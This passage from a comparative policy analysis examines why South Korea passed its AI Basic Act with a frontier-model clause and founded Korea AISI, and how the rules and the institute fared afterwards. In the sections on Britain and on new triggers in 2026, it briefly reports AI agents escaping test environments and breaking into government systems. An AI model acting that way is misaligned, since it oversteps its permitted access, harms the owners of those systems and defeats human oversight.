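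The frontier clause, Article 32, is the hardest part of the Act to reconcile with the article by Lee-Makiyama and colleagues. They write that the Act does not "explicitly single out general-purpose AI with distinct obligations". They present Article 32 as a duty on AI businesses in general, and mention a computing threshold only among the details that the government still had to settle. The clause never uses the term "general-purpose", but it applies only to systems above the threshold, and in practice developers use that much computing for models meant for many different tasks. Article 32 therefore regulates much the same kind of model as the EU's rules on systemic risk.

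South Korea copied only part of the European scheme. The EU requires providers of nearly all general-purpose models to meet basic duties, such as publishing a summary of the training data, and adds stricter duties for models with systemic risk. South Korea has an equivalent only for the stricter duties. The European Commission can also apply those duties to a model below the EU's threshold, whereas South Korea's Article 32 never applies below its threshold.

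The argument about strictness also has limited bearing on where the idea came from, because a government can emulate a foreign rule and still make it easy to follow. The small fines and narrow coverage show that lawmakers did not want Europe's burdens, but not that they thought of a computing threshold independently. The comparison with American executive orders even supports a foreign origin for the clause, since the most important of those orders contained the 10^26 figure.

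### The network of safety institutes

Korea AISI's foreign model was a group of allied institutes. On the first day of the Seoul summit, the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced that the United States wanted to build an international network of these institutes. The United States hosted the first meeting, in San Francisco that November, and became the network's chair. The network had ten members, including the EU, Canada, France, Singapore and Japan, according to The Asia Business Daily.

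South Korea gained practical contacts from joining the network. It promised to sign agreements with Britain, the United States, Canada, Singapore and Japan on exchanging technology, staff and policies, and the director of its safety institute returned from San Francisco with methods for marking AI-generated content. A country without a safety institute would have found these exchanges harder to organise, but it could still join. Australia and Kenya were founding members although neither had a dedicated institute at the time.

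Neither the United States nor Britain is known to have asked South Korea to found an institute. They may have asked privately, since allied officials had many opportunities before and during the summit. If they did, the South Korean government needed little persuading, because its science minister had returned from Bletchley interested in the idea.

Other technical cooperation came too late to explain the founding. On 24 December 2024, TTA, a Korean standards association, announced the "close alignment" of Korean and American frameworks for trustworthy AI, according to the news page of the Korea AI Safety Institute. The announcement came nearly a month after the institute opened and two days before the Assembly's final vote. The main American framework of this type, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is voluntary. Comparing it with a Korean framework helps companies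 that use both but does not require either country to legislate.

American priorities then changed. In October 2025, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told an audience in Japan that "we reject global governance of AI innovation", the American Institute of Physics reported. The same week, the White House announced a technology agreement that would move Korea AISI's partnership with its American counterpart towards "metrology and standards innovation", meaning better measurement and common technical standards. The White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025) uses almost identical wording for the Japanese institute, so this was a general American policy rather than a response to South Korea's actions.

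The foreign example probably gave South Korea the idea for its institute, and the network gave it a reason to have one running by late 2024. Neither forced South Korea to create an institute, since it could have joined the network with a research team at ETRI, as its April 2024 plan would have allowed.

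## Comparison with other countries

All four proposed triggers were present in South Korea by 2024, so their effects are hard to separate using Korean evidence alone. Other countries had only some of the triggers. Hosting a summit is not necessary for founding an institute if another country founded one without hosting, and it is not sufficient for passing a frontier law if a host country passed none.

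The philosopher John Stuart Mill described the classic versions of this reasoning in 1843. In his method of agreement, a researcher takes cases with the same outcome and looks for the one circumstance they share. In his method of difference, the researcher compares two cases that differ only in one circumstance and the outcome, and concludes that the circumstance caused the difference. Both methods work badly with a handful of governments. No two countries differ in only one respect, and with seven or eight cases, several causes will usually fit equally well. The methods also require independent cases, but the governments that founded AI safety institutes attended the same summits and copied one another. Japan founded its institute without hosting a summit, so hosting isn't always necessary, but it could still have prompted South Korea to found its own.

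### Seven countries and South Korea

The summits in this series took place at Bletchley Park in 2023, Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026. The table includes the United Arab Emirates (UAE) because it has a prominent model developer but no safety institute.

| Country | Hosted a summit | National model developer (example) | Institute | Binding duty on frontier developers | Alliance with the US |
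|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | November 2023 | Google DeepMind (American-owned) | November 2023 | None; government sought powers in October 2026 | NATO |
| Japan | No | NTT | February 2024 | None | Defence treaty |
| Singapore | No | AI Singapore, a state programme | May 2024 | None | Partner without a defence treaty |
| France | February 2025 | Mistral AI | January 2025 | Only through EU law | NATO |
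| Canada | No | Cohere | November 2024 | None | NATO |
| India | February 2026 | Sarvam AI | January 2025 | None | Partner without a defence treaty |
| UAE | No | Technology Innovation Institute | None | None | Partner without a defence treaty |
| South Korea | May 2024 | LG AI Research | November 2024 | Article 32 | Defence treaty |

The entries on duties rely mainly on *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, for which Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) searched laws and official guidance up to 30 July 2026. Apart from the EU, South Korea was the only jurisdiction they found that had chosen to put binding duties on providers of general-purpose models.

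None of the eight countries counts as having a frontier developer, because none has a locally headquartered company that has trained a model above California's threshold of 10^26 operations. Mistral and Cohere haven't trained a model that large, and DeepMind belongs to an American company. If any of these countries imposed a duty on developers of frontier models, it would therefore apply mainly to foreign companies at first.

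### Institutes in countries that did not host

Most of the early institutes were in places that had not hosted a summit. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, counted seven jurisdictions with such a body in October 2024, a month before Korea AISI opened: the United Kingdom, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. Only the United Kingdom had hosted, and France was preparing to. (Korea AISI was the sixth national institute only if one leaves out the EU's AI Office, which is a regulator, and the French evaluation centre.)

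Even the British institute began seven months before the Bletchley summit, as a taskforce on advanced models that the government announced in April 2023 with £100 million in funding. The government renamed the taskforce in September and turned it into the institute in November. The government's interest in advanced models apparently led it both to found the institute and to hold the summit.

Japan founded its institute three months before the Seoul summit. The hosting explanation fits Japan only if hosting includes similar roles, such as chairing the G7, which Japan did in 2023 and used to start the Hiroshima Process on rules for advanced AI. But the explanation then becomes a claim that governments active in AI diplomacy tend to found institutes, which is hard to distinguish from the view that they copy one another.

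Singapore fits the hosting explanation least well. In May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit, it designated its Digital Trust Centre, which it had set up with $37 million in 2022, as its safety institute. South Korea announced that month that it would use ETRI in much the same way. Singapore thus also relied on an existing institution, though it was not hosting the summit. It has no defence treaty with the United States, so an alliance was not necessary for this step either.

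Judging by the dates, summits still appear to have mattered. Araujo and colleagues observe that Bletchley and Seoul were both key events for announcements about institutes from various countries. Canada announced its institute in April 2024 and launched it in November, the month the institutes met in San Francisco. Such meetings can evidently serve as deadlines for attending governments as well as for the host.

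Araujo and colleagues described a type of institute common to Britain, the United States and Japan. It was a small technical body inside government that focused on safety tests and had no power to regulate. They did not try to explain why institutes had spread, but they thought France might start a second wave that gave more weight to innovation and so appealed to more countries. Korea AISI, which opened a month later with the official goal of supporting Korean companies, already fitted that description.

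### Hosts, members and institutes

Schwab and colleagues cover twenty jurisdictions, which allows a rougher test with more cases. Eleven of them have a safety institute or similar body. The next table counts these by whether they had hosted a summit and whether they were founding members of the international network of institutes.

| Group | Jurisdictions | With an institute | With binding duties of their own on providers of general-purpose models |
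|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted a summit by 2026 | 4 | 4 | 1 (South Korea) |
| Had not hosted | 16 | 7 | 1 (EU) |
| Founding member of the network | 9 | 8 | 2 (South Korea, EU) |
| Not a founding member | 11 | 3 | 0 |

All four hosts have an institute, compared with seven of the other 16 jurisdictions. If eleven institutes fell at random among twenty jurisdictions, the chance that four particular ones would all get one is:

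(11 × 10 × 9 × 8) ÷ (20 × 19 × 18 × 17) ≈ 7%

This is modest evidence that hosting is correlated with having an institute. It is weaker than the figure suggests because the jurisdictions are not a random sample and did not decide independently. A government that already cares about AI safety is also more likely to offer to host, so interest in safety may lead to hosting rather than result from it.

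The dates support hosting a summit as the trigger in only some of these cases. France announced its present institute days before the Paris summit, which fits this explanation, but Araujo and colleagues had already counted a French evaluation centre the previous year. India announced its institute about a year before its summit, and the British taskforce preceded the Bletchley summit.

Membership in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes is a better predictor of having an institute than hosting an AI summit. This is partly circular, since several governments were in the network because they had an institute. Australia is a more informative case because it joined without a dedicated institute and has since founded one. Kenya also joined without one and still has none, so membership doesn't guarantee an institute.

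The UAE's experience suggests that having a strong developer does not necessarily lead a state to found an AI safety institute. The country's Technology Innovation Institute signed the Seoul safety commitments, but the government did not create a public body to test models. In June 2026 it established a Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data, which, unlike Korea AISI, has enforcement powers. Singapore's government founded an institute even though the country had no commercial model developer comparable to Naver or Mistral.

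The comparison therefore favours the explanation that South Korea founded Korea AISI to follow the example of other governments. So many similar countries founded an institute between late 2023 and early 2025 that South Korea would have been unusual without one. Hosting the AI Seoul Summit remains a plausible reason why it made the commitment in May 2024, but a comparison of countries is not precise enough to test an explanation of the timing.

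### Hosts without a frontier law

The record for the statute is quite different. None of the other three hosts has passed a frontier duty of its own.

The United Kingdom is the best comparison because it had all four proposed triggers. It hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley, had a leading laboratory in London, wanted to be a major AI power, and was a close ally of the United States with access to the same foreign examples as South Korea. Three years after the summit, its institute still tested models by agreement with the companies. *Guardrails for growth*, a November 2026 report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists what British law lacks, including statutory powers of access to models, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop.

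The British government had begun to act a month earlier, on 12 October 2026, when it announced new security measures, including changes to legislation and a new incident response, according to Muncaster's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026). *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the government also proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Ministers had still not agreed how far the rules should go or which risks they should address, according to Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026).

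The committee argues that recent incidents have damaged public trust, and mentions AI agents that escaped from test environments and entered government systems. If such incidents finally lead to a British frontier AI law, that law will have had a trigger that South Korea did not have in 2024.

France has binding rules on frontier developers, but only because EU law applies there. EU governments approved those rules nine months before the Paris summit. The French government itself has added only guidance and strategy, according to Schwab and colleagues. India has issued a good deal of guidance on AI, but only one of its nine documents in the study is binding, and it regulates online intermediaries such as social media platforms.

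France and India are weak tests of the hosting explanation because their summits focused less on safety. The French organisers replaced "Safety" with "Action" in the name and gave more attention to innovation, and Free Press Journal's *Swiss President Guy Parmelin Hails India's Global, AI Leadership* (2026) calls the Indian event the AI Impact Summit. If the explanation applies only to hosts of safety summits, the United Kingdom is the only other case, and it had no frontier AI law.

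Switzerland will provide another case when it hosts the next summit in Geneva in 2027. It has an institute but no binding law on general-purpose models. The summit's planned focus is trustworthy, human-centred and inclusive AI, according to *Switzerland to Host 2027 World AI Summit in Geneva* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI. If Switzerland passed a frontier law around that time, it would be the first evidence from outside South Korea for the hosting explanation.

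The EU passed its frontier AI law, the AI Act, without hosting a summit, so hosting was not necessary for such a law either. It had proposed the act more than two years before the summits began.

### Japan's law and South Korea's

Japan is the closest match to South Korea for a comparison using Mill's method of difference. Both countries are industrial democracies in East Asia with American defence treaties, large electronics companies and important European markets. Both founded safety institutes in 2024 and passed general AI laws within about half a year of each other. South Korea's law has a frontier clause backed by corrective orders and fines. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, with no penalties for companies, as Prabhakar, R S and colleagues explain in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026).

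Japan considered binding AI rules in May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit, but later chose a softer law. That month, the government's AI Strategy Council published a draft paper on whether binding rules might become necessary, and a working group suggested a "responsible AI" bill that would have replaced voluntary guidelines with legal duties, according to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025).

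The desire for a strong AI industry doesn't explain the difference either, because nearly every government in the table shares it, but only South Korea passed a law with a frontier duty by its own choice. Japan and Singapore have no such duty, though both have invested in AI. In January 2025 Japan opened a public supercomputer with 6,128 Nvidia H200 processors, the kind of investment South Korea was still planning. Singapore has committed one billion Singapore dollars to AI over five years.

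One remaining difference between Japan and South Korea is that South Korea hosted an AI summit, which could explain their different outcomes if these were the only two countries compared. But their parliaments also differed. Korean lawmakers had been proposing legal duties for high-risk AI since 2021, and by mid-2024 these duties were standard in bills from both sides. The United Kingdom also hosted a summit, but it had no general AI bill of this kind before parliament and passed no frontier law. This suggests that the Korean bills are a better explanation than hosting.

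Japan may also have had less need for a statute. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand guidance from a ministry to mean "obey". The state can also impose conditions as a customer, as in Japan's 2026 guideline on buying generative AI, which requires suppliers to pass checks before release and again after a major update. Japan and South Korea may therefore differ less in practice than in their laws.

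### Binding law in twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues studied the EU and 19 "AI middle powers", which they define as places that influence how people use AI but have no frontier developer. They chose these jurisdictions for variety, including regional spread, and for languages they could read. The results don't represent the world as a whole.

Five researchers searched official texts and recorded every section that dealt with one of four subjects:

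- assessment of systemic risks
- evaluation of models and verification of claims about them
- prohibitions, and monitoring for serious incidents
- reporting of serious incidents

The comparison records each provision's legal force and whom it addressed, and notes where a complete search on a subject found nothing. Of the 382 provisions, drawn from 101 documents, 85 (22%) were in binding law. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions had no binding provisions of their own.

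| Jurisdiction | Provisions | Binding | Share binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 44 | 12 | 27% |
| UAE | 32 | 2 | 6% |
| Japan | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| India | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| South Korea | 16 | 8 | 50% |
| All twenty jurisdictions | 382 | 85 | 22% |

South Korea has fewer provisions than the other four countries, but half of them are binding. All 12 British provisions are in laws on online safety and crime, and none puts a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model. Only South Korea and the EU impose a duty that depends on a property of the model, such as the computing power used to train it. Schwab and colleagues call South Korea the "regional outlier" in Asia.

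They also write that South Korea legislated "of its own accord". The phrase distinguishes South Korea from France and Germany, whose binding rules come from the EU. Korean lawmakers may still have borrowed the computing threshold from abroad.

The study's abstract states that no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models, but a later chapter counts Article 30 of the Korean Act as such a requirement. The abstract is probably right, because Article 30 is mainly about helping companies obtain certification. None of the researchers read Korean well, so they used AI translation, checked it by translating the results back, and had an outside expert review their findings. The study's totals measure only how much text a country has on these subjects, because each section counts once regardless of how demanding it is.

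Another survey also found that more countries had set up institutions than had controls on models. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by a group of mostly Chinese experts, assessed 24 countries from public information. More than half had stable arrangements for coordinating agencies and dedicated regulation, but only about a fifth had them for limiting risks when a model goes into use. Institutes are cheap and provoke hardly any opposition, so their spread does little to explain why a parliament would pass a binding duty.

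### Bills that did not pass

Lawmakers in other countries also wanted binding duties on AI providers. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria all have general AI bills with mandatory duties, and none has hosted a summit in the series. Schwab and colleagues note that three of them rank in the lower half of their sample for national weight in AI, while countries with larger AI industries have mostly preferred voluntary rules. They leave open whether this pattern holds generally. If it does, it is evidence against the champions and ambition explanations, under which we would expect frontier duties in countries with strong AI industries.

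All four bills were still before parliament in July 2026. Chile's government had written a bill modelled closely on the EU's AI Act, but one Chilean expert said that academics, companies and civil society groups all opposed it at public hearings. That expert and another said that the administration that took office in March 2026 had not supported the bill. Canada's 2022 bill on "high-impact" systems lapsed in January 2025, when the prime minister had Parliament suspended. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that a general AI law was unlikely because the government's priority was to commercialise the technology.

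The foreign example was available to everyone and led to many drafts, but only South Korea passed one. Foreign influence can explain what Article 32 contains, as the European and American thresholds suggest, but not why the clause became law in South Korea while similar ideas stalled elsewhere.

In South Korea and the EU, unlike in Japan, Singapore, India and the United Kingdom in 2024, the rule on large models was part of a general AI law that legislators had already been debating for years. The European Commission's 2021 proposal contained no computing threshold, and negotiators added one later. Korean lawmakers likewise proposed duties on high-risk uses well before anyone proposed a threshold. Both cases fit Howlett's idea of a spillover window.

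Two cases are very few for the method of agreement, and California passed its frontier law as a separate statute. But California is home to several of the companies it regulates. A country without a frontier developer would find it hard to justify a separate law about the largest models to voters, but could easily justify adding an article to a popular bill. Canada and Brazil also had general bills, so having one was not enough by itself. South Korea's bill also had the support of both main parties, and the country's industry complained about the details without trying to stop the law.

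## How the rules and the institute fared after the summit

By the middle of 2025, most of the conditions behind the four explanations had changed. The summit was a year old, and its host, President Yoon, had lost office. President Trump had revoked Biden's order on AI. Korean companies had seen the text of the Act and were asking for a delay. Only the state's ambition to build frontier models was still growing. We can therefore use the period that followed to see which institutions could survive without the conditions thought to have produced them.

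### The decree and the grace period

MSIT planned to publish a draft of the enforcement decree by the end of June 2025 but missed the deadline, according to the Stimson Center. The change of government that month may explain some of the delay. The first draft, with 34 provisions, came out on 8 September. On 12 November the ministry opened a 40-day consultation on a revised version. The government issued the final decree one day before it took effect.

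The September draft mentioned a possible grace period, and in November the ministry promised to impose no fines for at least a year. The internet companies' association had asked for a three-year postponement of the Act, and at least one lawmaker had proposed waiting until January 2029. The Stimson Center attributes the grace period to the association's request and to the EU's delays in applying its own AI Act.

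The companies therefore got part of what they wanted. Their duties began on schedule in January 2026, but they would face no fines until at least January 2027. The delay in fines fits the champions explanation, because the companies had complained, and it fits the foreign-pressure explanation equally well, because the EU was delaying too. It gives little reason to prefer one explanation over the other.

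The computing threshold is more informative. MSIT proposed 10^26 operations about eight months after Trump revoked the order that introduced the figure. If South Korea had only been following Washington, the revocation would have given the ministry a good excuse to make Article 32 as weak as possible or ask the Assembly to repeal it. The ministry did neither, though it still had examples to follow in Europe and California.

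### The first year of enforcement

Fines were suspended during the grace period, so a lack of fines in 2026 would not show whether MSIT was willing to punish companies. The ministry could still issue corrective orders, but it would not fine a company for ignoring one until the period ended.

Staffing is better evidence of how seriously the government took the rules. The National Information Society Agency (NIA), a public body that supports digital policy, handles much of the practical work on high-impact AI. In October 2026 an opposition lawmaker, Kim Sun-min, obtained figures showing that all eight NIA employees assigned to this work also had other duties (최, 2026, *고영향 AI 담당 8명 전원 겸직⋯NIA "증원 검토"*). The agency's plan put the work at about 30% of their load. If that applies to each of them, the total is about 2.4 full-time posts. The agency's head conceded that staffing had been inadequate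 and said he would consider adding people.

Officials say that no Korean service currently counts as high-impact. If they are right, a small team may be enough, but someone has to check that claim, and doing so would take more than a few part-time employees.

The Act also provides for an AI policy centre, which would help the government plan and study the effects of AI. The government had not set one up by July 2026, the Stimson Center found, whereas Korea AISI opened before the Act passed. Unlike the policy centre, the institute had foreign counterparts and an international meeting to attend. This slightly supports the view that foreign examples and diplomatic deadlines mattered, though other state research bodies could do much of the policy centre's work.

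### The renamed committee

In September 2025 the government expanded the National AI Committee and renamed it the National AI Strategy Committee. Kyoungsic Min, the privacy lawyer who had described the debates on the bill, argues in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* that the new name reflects a shift in the committee's focus from oversight to economic growth. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published the article as an opinion piece and takes no position of its own.

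The new name fits what the committee was already doing, since its first agenda in 2024 was mainly about strategy and industry. Any shift away from oversight happened before the renaming.

ITIF has almost the opposite complaint, that the committee has too much power over regulation. Under Article 8, when the committee recommends a change to a law or system, the responsible ministry has to plan how to carry it out. ITIF would leave such decisions to specialised ministries, because a health ministry understands medical AI better than a central committee can. By September 2025 the committee had eight subcommittees, on subjects such as data, defence and industrial applications, but none had safety in its title. The committee could therefore strengthen safety rules, but it had no obvious group whose main job was to propose them.

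### Are the rules symbolic or a burden?

Min argues more broadly that MSIT postponed the law's consequences and narrowed its reach until the regulatory part was "largely symbolic". He points out that the ministry's documents describe the grace period's effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". The ministry also declined to add any areas to the high-impact list, set the computing threshold at ten times the European level, and required only the largest foreign companies to appoint a representative. Min concludes that meaningful oversight will have to come from the data protection law, whose regulator has real powers.

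Min was premature in calling the grace period "multi-year", since he acknowledged that the ministry had not decided how long it would last. But his main prediction has held up well for the frontier clause and the high-impact rules, since the government knew of no model or domestic service that fell under either when they took effect. A case from that month shows the limits of the labelling rules. Users of Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, could turn ordinary photographs into sexual images. The Stimson Center points out that the Act would have required only a watermark on such an image, with a small fine for leaving it out. The victims would have had to rely on the separate law against sexual deepfakes.

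ITIF calls the same Act a set of "blunt regulatory mandates". It objects that the definition of an AI system could cover statistical models in a spreadsheet, and that the high-impact rules require self-assessments and documentation but no check on whether the product works safely. It wants ministries to set measurable outcomes and a national standards institute to design tests for those outcomes. It also argues that labels are easy to remove and do little against disinformation or deepfakes.

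ITIF wrote before the decree was final, and the finished rules are lighter than it feared. Most of the paperwork it describes applies to high-impact AI, which officials interpret so narrowly that almost no company has to do it. Companies still have to find out whether they are covered, and that burden falls most heavily on start-ups.

The labelling duty is the clearest example of a rule with practical effects. In the summer of 2026, two lawmakers proposed changes to it, one of which would exempt minor edits. The effort to ease the duty suggests that companies had noticed it.

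ITIF and Min also agree more than their language suggests. ITIF asked for a grace period, which Min treats as proof that the law is toothless, but it also wanted higher penalties for systemic or repeated breaches. It proposed that Korea AISI test AI systems already in use and publish its findings. In its first year, the Act seems to require both too much paperwork from small companies and too little safety from large ones.

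Min's account is the more useful of the two for explaining what triggered the law, because the grace period is one more sign that fear of frontier models was not the main motive. But Min's evidence is about the decree, and a ministry can weaken a law that others passed for sincere reasons.

### Korea AISI after two years

The institute remained active after the summit. Shortly before its second anniversary in November 2026, its director, Kim Myung-joo, told ZDNet Korea that it had evaluated the safety of models in the national foundation model project. He said it had also helped assess AI systems before Kakao and the National Assembly deployed them, and had worked with a Singaporean research body on tests for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

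The work on the national project is the best evidence so far that companies would accept testing along with state chips and money, which is one prediction of the ambition explanation. The project's published scores had no separate category for safety, so a poor safety result may not have hurt a team much. But the state had its safety institute test the state's own candidates for a frontier model, which would be odd if the institute were only for show.

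Its resources remain small. 김 (2026), in *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*, reports figures that the ruling-party lawmaker Lee Jeong-heon obtained from the ministry and the institute:

| Country | Staff | Planned staff | Budget (billion won) |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 6 technical evaluators | Not given | 8.9 |
| United States | 34 | 80 | about 23 |
| Japan | 31 | 60 in 2026, about 200 in the long term | more than 80 |
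| United Kingdom | about 200, more than half of them technical | Not given | about 122 |

The staff figures are not fully comparable, because the Korean one leaves out the institute's policy and technology sections while the British total covers everyone. The budgets are a better guide, and Britain's is nearly 14 times as large. Korea AISI also has only five servers for running models, two of them rented. Lee's office doubts that this is enough to properly test models with trillions of parameters.

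The institute has grown since it was founded. If South Korea had created it because it was hosting the summit, the institute should have shrunk afterward. But its survival is only slight evidence against that explanation, because institutions tend to outlast the reasons they were created.

Korea AISI tests mainly domestic models and has no guaranteed access to models before their release. Kim said that companies do not let the institute in just because it wants to evaluate their products, and that access would have to come through diplomacy and new rules. The institute also can't approve or block a release. It is therefore much more useful for checking Korean products than for checking frontier models made abroad.

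Kim's plans still emphasise helping companies. He wants other countries to recognise Korean test results so that exporters need not repeat similar tests in each market. He has also asked the government for an isolated test facility that Korean companies could share. His newer plans are aimed at the public. The institute intends to open a portal for reporting harm from AI, possibly in early 2027. In November 2026, the institute and MSIT recruited 80 volunteers to report errors and dangers.

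### Money for safety and money for models

Under the government's draft budget for 2027, MSIT would spend 9.4 trillion won on AI, 84% more than in 2026. Of this, 5.6 trillion would go towards top-tier models and technology, including 3.85 trillion for 10,000 of Nvidia's next-generation processors (서, 2026, *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*).

AI safety and trust would get 27.4 billion won. 박's *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (2026) put spending on performance and infrastructure at 224 times the safety figure. At a parliamentary audit in October, the ruling-party lawmaker Lee Ju-hee asked whether the government was pressing only the accelerator, according to Edaily's *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타…과기부, 12월 안전대책 발표(종합)* (2026).

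The ratio somewhat exaggerates the imbalance, because processors are expensive and safety research needs fewer of them. But a program to train generative AI specialists would cost 25 billion won, nearly as much as the whole safety and trust budget, and hardware prices don't affect that comparison.

These figures fit a modest version of the ambition explanation, in which the government keeps a safety programme alongside its main investment, but fit poorly with a stronger version, in which safety is a condition of reaching the frontier. Ryu Je-myung, the vice-minister responsible, explained the new frontier programme in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"* (안, 2026). He called it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies, but thought that about 5 trillion won of public money, matched by private investors, could produce a model comparable to China's best. He called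 such a model a strategic asset for national security.

### Foreign partners after the American change of course

Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the name of its AI institute in February 2025, and the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. South Korea kept the name Korea AISI and continued to work with American partners, which suggests that it had not founded the institute only to match its allies.

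One of these was the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank. IST and Korea AISI began discussing the Korean institute's AI Risk Map in July 2025, a month after the American renaming. The map, described in IST's *Putting Research into Policy Action* (2025), sorts risks by their causes, the stage at which they arise and the people or organisations involved, so that governments and companies can decide where to intervene. In November 2025 a Korean delegation visited Washington and proposed joint work on risks to national security. IST expected Korea AISI to release the map soon afterwards.

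Working on national security brought Korea AISI closer to American and British priorities. But IST is not part of the US government, and a Korean institute had its own reasons to worry about cyberattacks. The episode suggests that foreign governments influenced what the institute worked on more than whether it survived.

### The amendments of summer 2026

Between 22 June and 3 August 2026, lawmakers filed nine bills to amend the Act, which had been in force for less than seven months. The table, based on *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026), shows seven of them.

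| Lead sponsor | Side | Proposed change | Effect on duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim Hyun | Ruling party | Companies must limit what AI agents are allowed to do and manage risks from connected systems | Stricter |
| Lee Hoon-ki | Ruling party | Companies may use non-personal data to train AI | Looser |
| Kim Woo-young | Ruling party | No label needed for minor edits such as colour correction | Looser |
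| Chae Hyun-il | Ruling party | Public bodies must review security and control access before using AI | Stricter |
| Ahn Cheol-soo | Opposition | Developers add machine-readable labels; service providers add visible ones | Clearer |
| Kim Seong-won | Opposition | The state may designate and manage high-risk models | Stricter |
| Jeon Jong-deok | Opposition | AI that assigns or manages workers counts as high-impact | Stricter |

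The bills have conflicting aims, so they do not show a general turn towards regulation. Three of the four stricter bills deal with security, which most of the 2024 bills did not, and one of those three deals specifically with AI agents.

Kim Seong-won's bill of 3 August goes furthest on frontier AI. It would give the state a legal basis for designating models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. Its stated reasons are that highly capable models have made new threats real, and that the Act has no adequate system for managing high-risk models or the cyberthreats they create. It names no particular model. Designation would depend on the danger a model poses rather than the computing power used to train it, so the government might be able to act on a model below the threshold in Article 32. The European Commission already has a comparable power.

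Kim's earlier AI bill, from 2024, was one of the two most permissive and placed no duty on large models. He sponsored both bills in the same Assembly, after the Seoul summit, so the summit can't explain why he changed his mind. His party had gone into opposition between the two bills, which may have made him readier to demand action from the government. But that would not explain why ruling-party lawmakers were proposing new security duties in the same weeks.

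### The safety plan and the November decisions

MSIT gave a similar reason when it announced, on 30 September, a working group of about 25 people to help prepare a master plan for AI safety, due in December. The ministry said the risks of the most advanced AI were becoming real, according to 김 (2026), in *정부, AI 안전 종합계획 마련…12월 수립 목표*. Its AI policy director, Lee Jin-su, said South Korea had so far laid the foundations for balancing innovation and safety, but now needed a stronger national response to advanced AI. The group includes Korean and foreign AI companies.

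Two weeks earlier, the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, had rejected slowing down. In *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지”* (박, 2026), he argued that moderating the pace is a different matter for a country that is still catching up than for a leading one. He wanted to press the accelerator firmly while having brakes that work. The article mentions as background OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which some people describe as the first artificial general intelligence.

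The strategy committee's decisions of 6 November were a response to the growing number of AI bills. Lawmakers had filed 477 bills mentioning AI in the first 29 months of the current Assembly, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's four years, or about 4.7 times as many per month. *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026) explains that, to keep the rules consistent, the committee decided ministries should amend the AI Basic Act or other existing laws before proposing new ones. The decisions emphasise clarifying companies' existing duties rather than adding to them. The government should still legislate quickly if AI misuse poses a real danger to people's lives, safety or fundamental rights and existing laws can't deal with it.

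Ha Jung-woo, who chaired the meeting, used to run Naver's AI safety research centre. According to 조, he said the framework should make the law predictable for companies and reassuring for the public. Bae, at the ministry, was formerly of LG, so two former executives of large AI developers now held leading positions in AI policy. The preference for clarity over new duties is what one would expect if the champions explanation were right, though any government facing 477 bills might want some order.

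The committee's stated reason for planning a separate law on defence and national security was that the original Act exempted them. Lawmakers had already questioned that exemption in December 2024, though more capable models may have made the gap seem more urgent.

The committee also set up seven task forces. One has until June 2027 to find ten ways to strengthen the national AI action plan for an age of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Another will work on resilience to cyberattacks, including plans for failures at AI data centres. When the government completed the action plan in February 2026, none of its fields had safety in the title, so the creation of the superintelligence task force suggests that concern about advanced AI grew during the year.

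### Whether stronger models were a new trigger

New model capabilities were probably one of the triggers in 2026. An opposition lawmaker and MSIT both said that threats from advanced AI had become real. MSIT was also defending rapid development, so it had little to gain from inventing dangers. Its statement therefore deserves more weight than its earlier claim that the institute followed from the summit.

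Developments abroad support this explanation. ZDNet Korea reported in November 2026 that the Australian government planned to require independent evaluations and incident reports from frontier AI companies. In September, OpenAI had told that government that one of its AI agents had broken into a government website. Britain was also seeking new powers that autumn. Because several countries moved within a few months, a shared cause such as more capable models is more plausible than a separate domestic reason in each. Imitation is also possible, but Kim Seong-won's bill came before the Australian and British announcements.

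In 2024, the ministry justified the Act mainly on economic grounds. The summit texts warned of severe risks, but no known Korean incident or evaluation prompted Article 32. In 2026, by contrast, officials and lawmakers discussed cyberattacks, agents and national security, and proposed measures aimed at those dangers. If fear of powerful models had been the main trigger in 2024, the record from that year should look more like the record from 2026.
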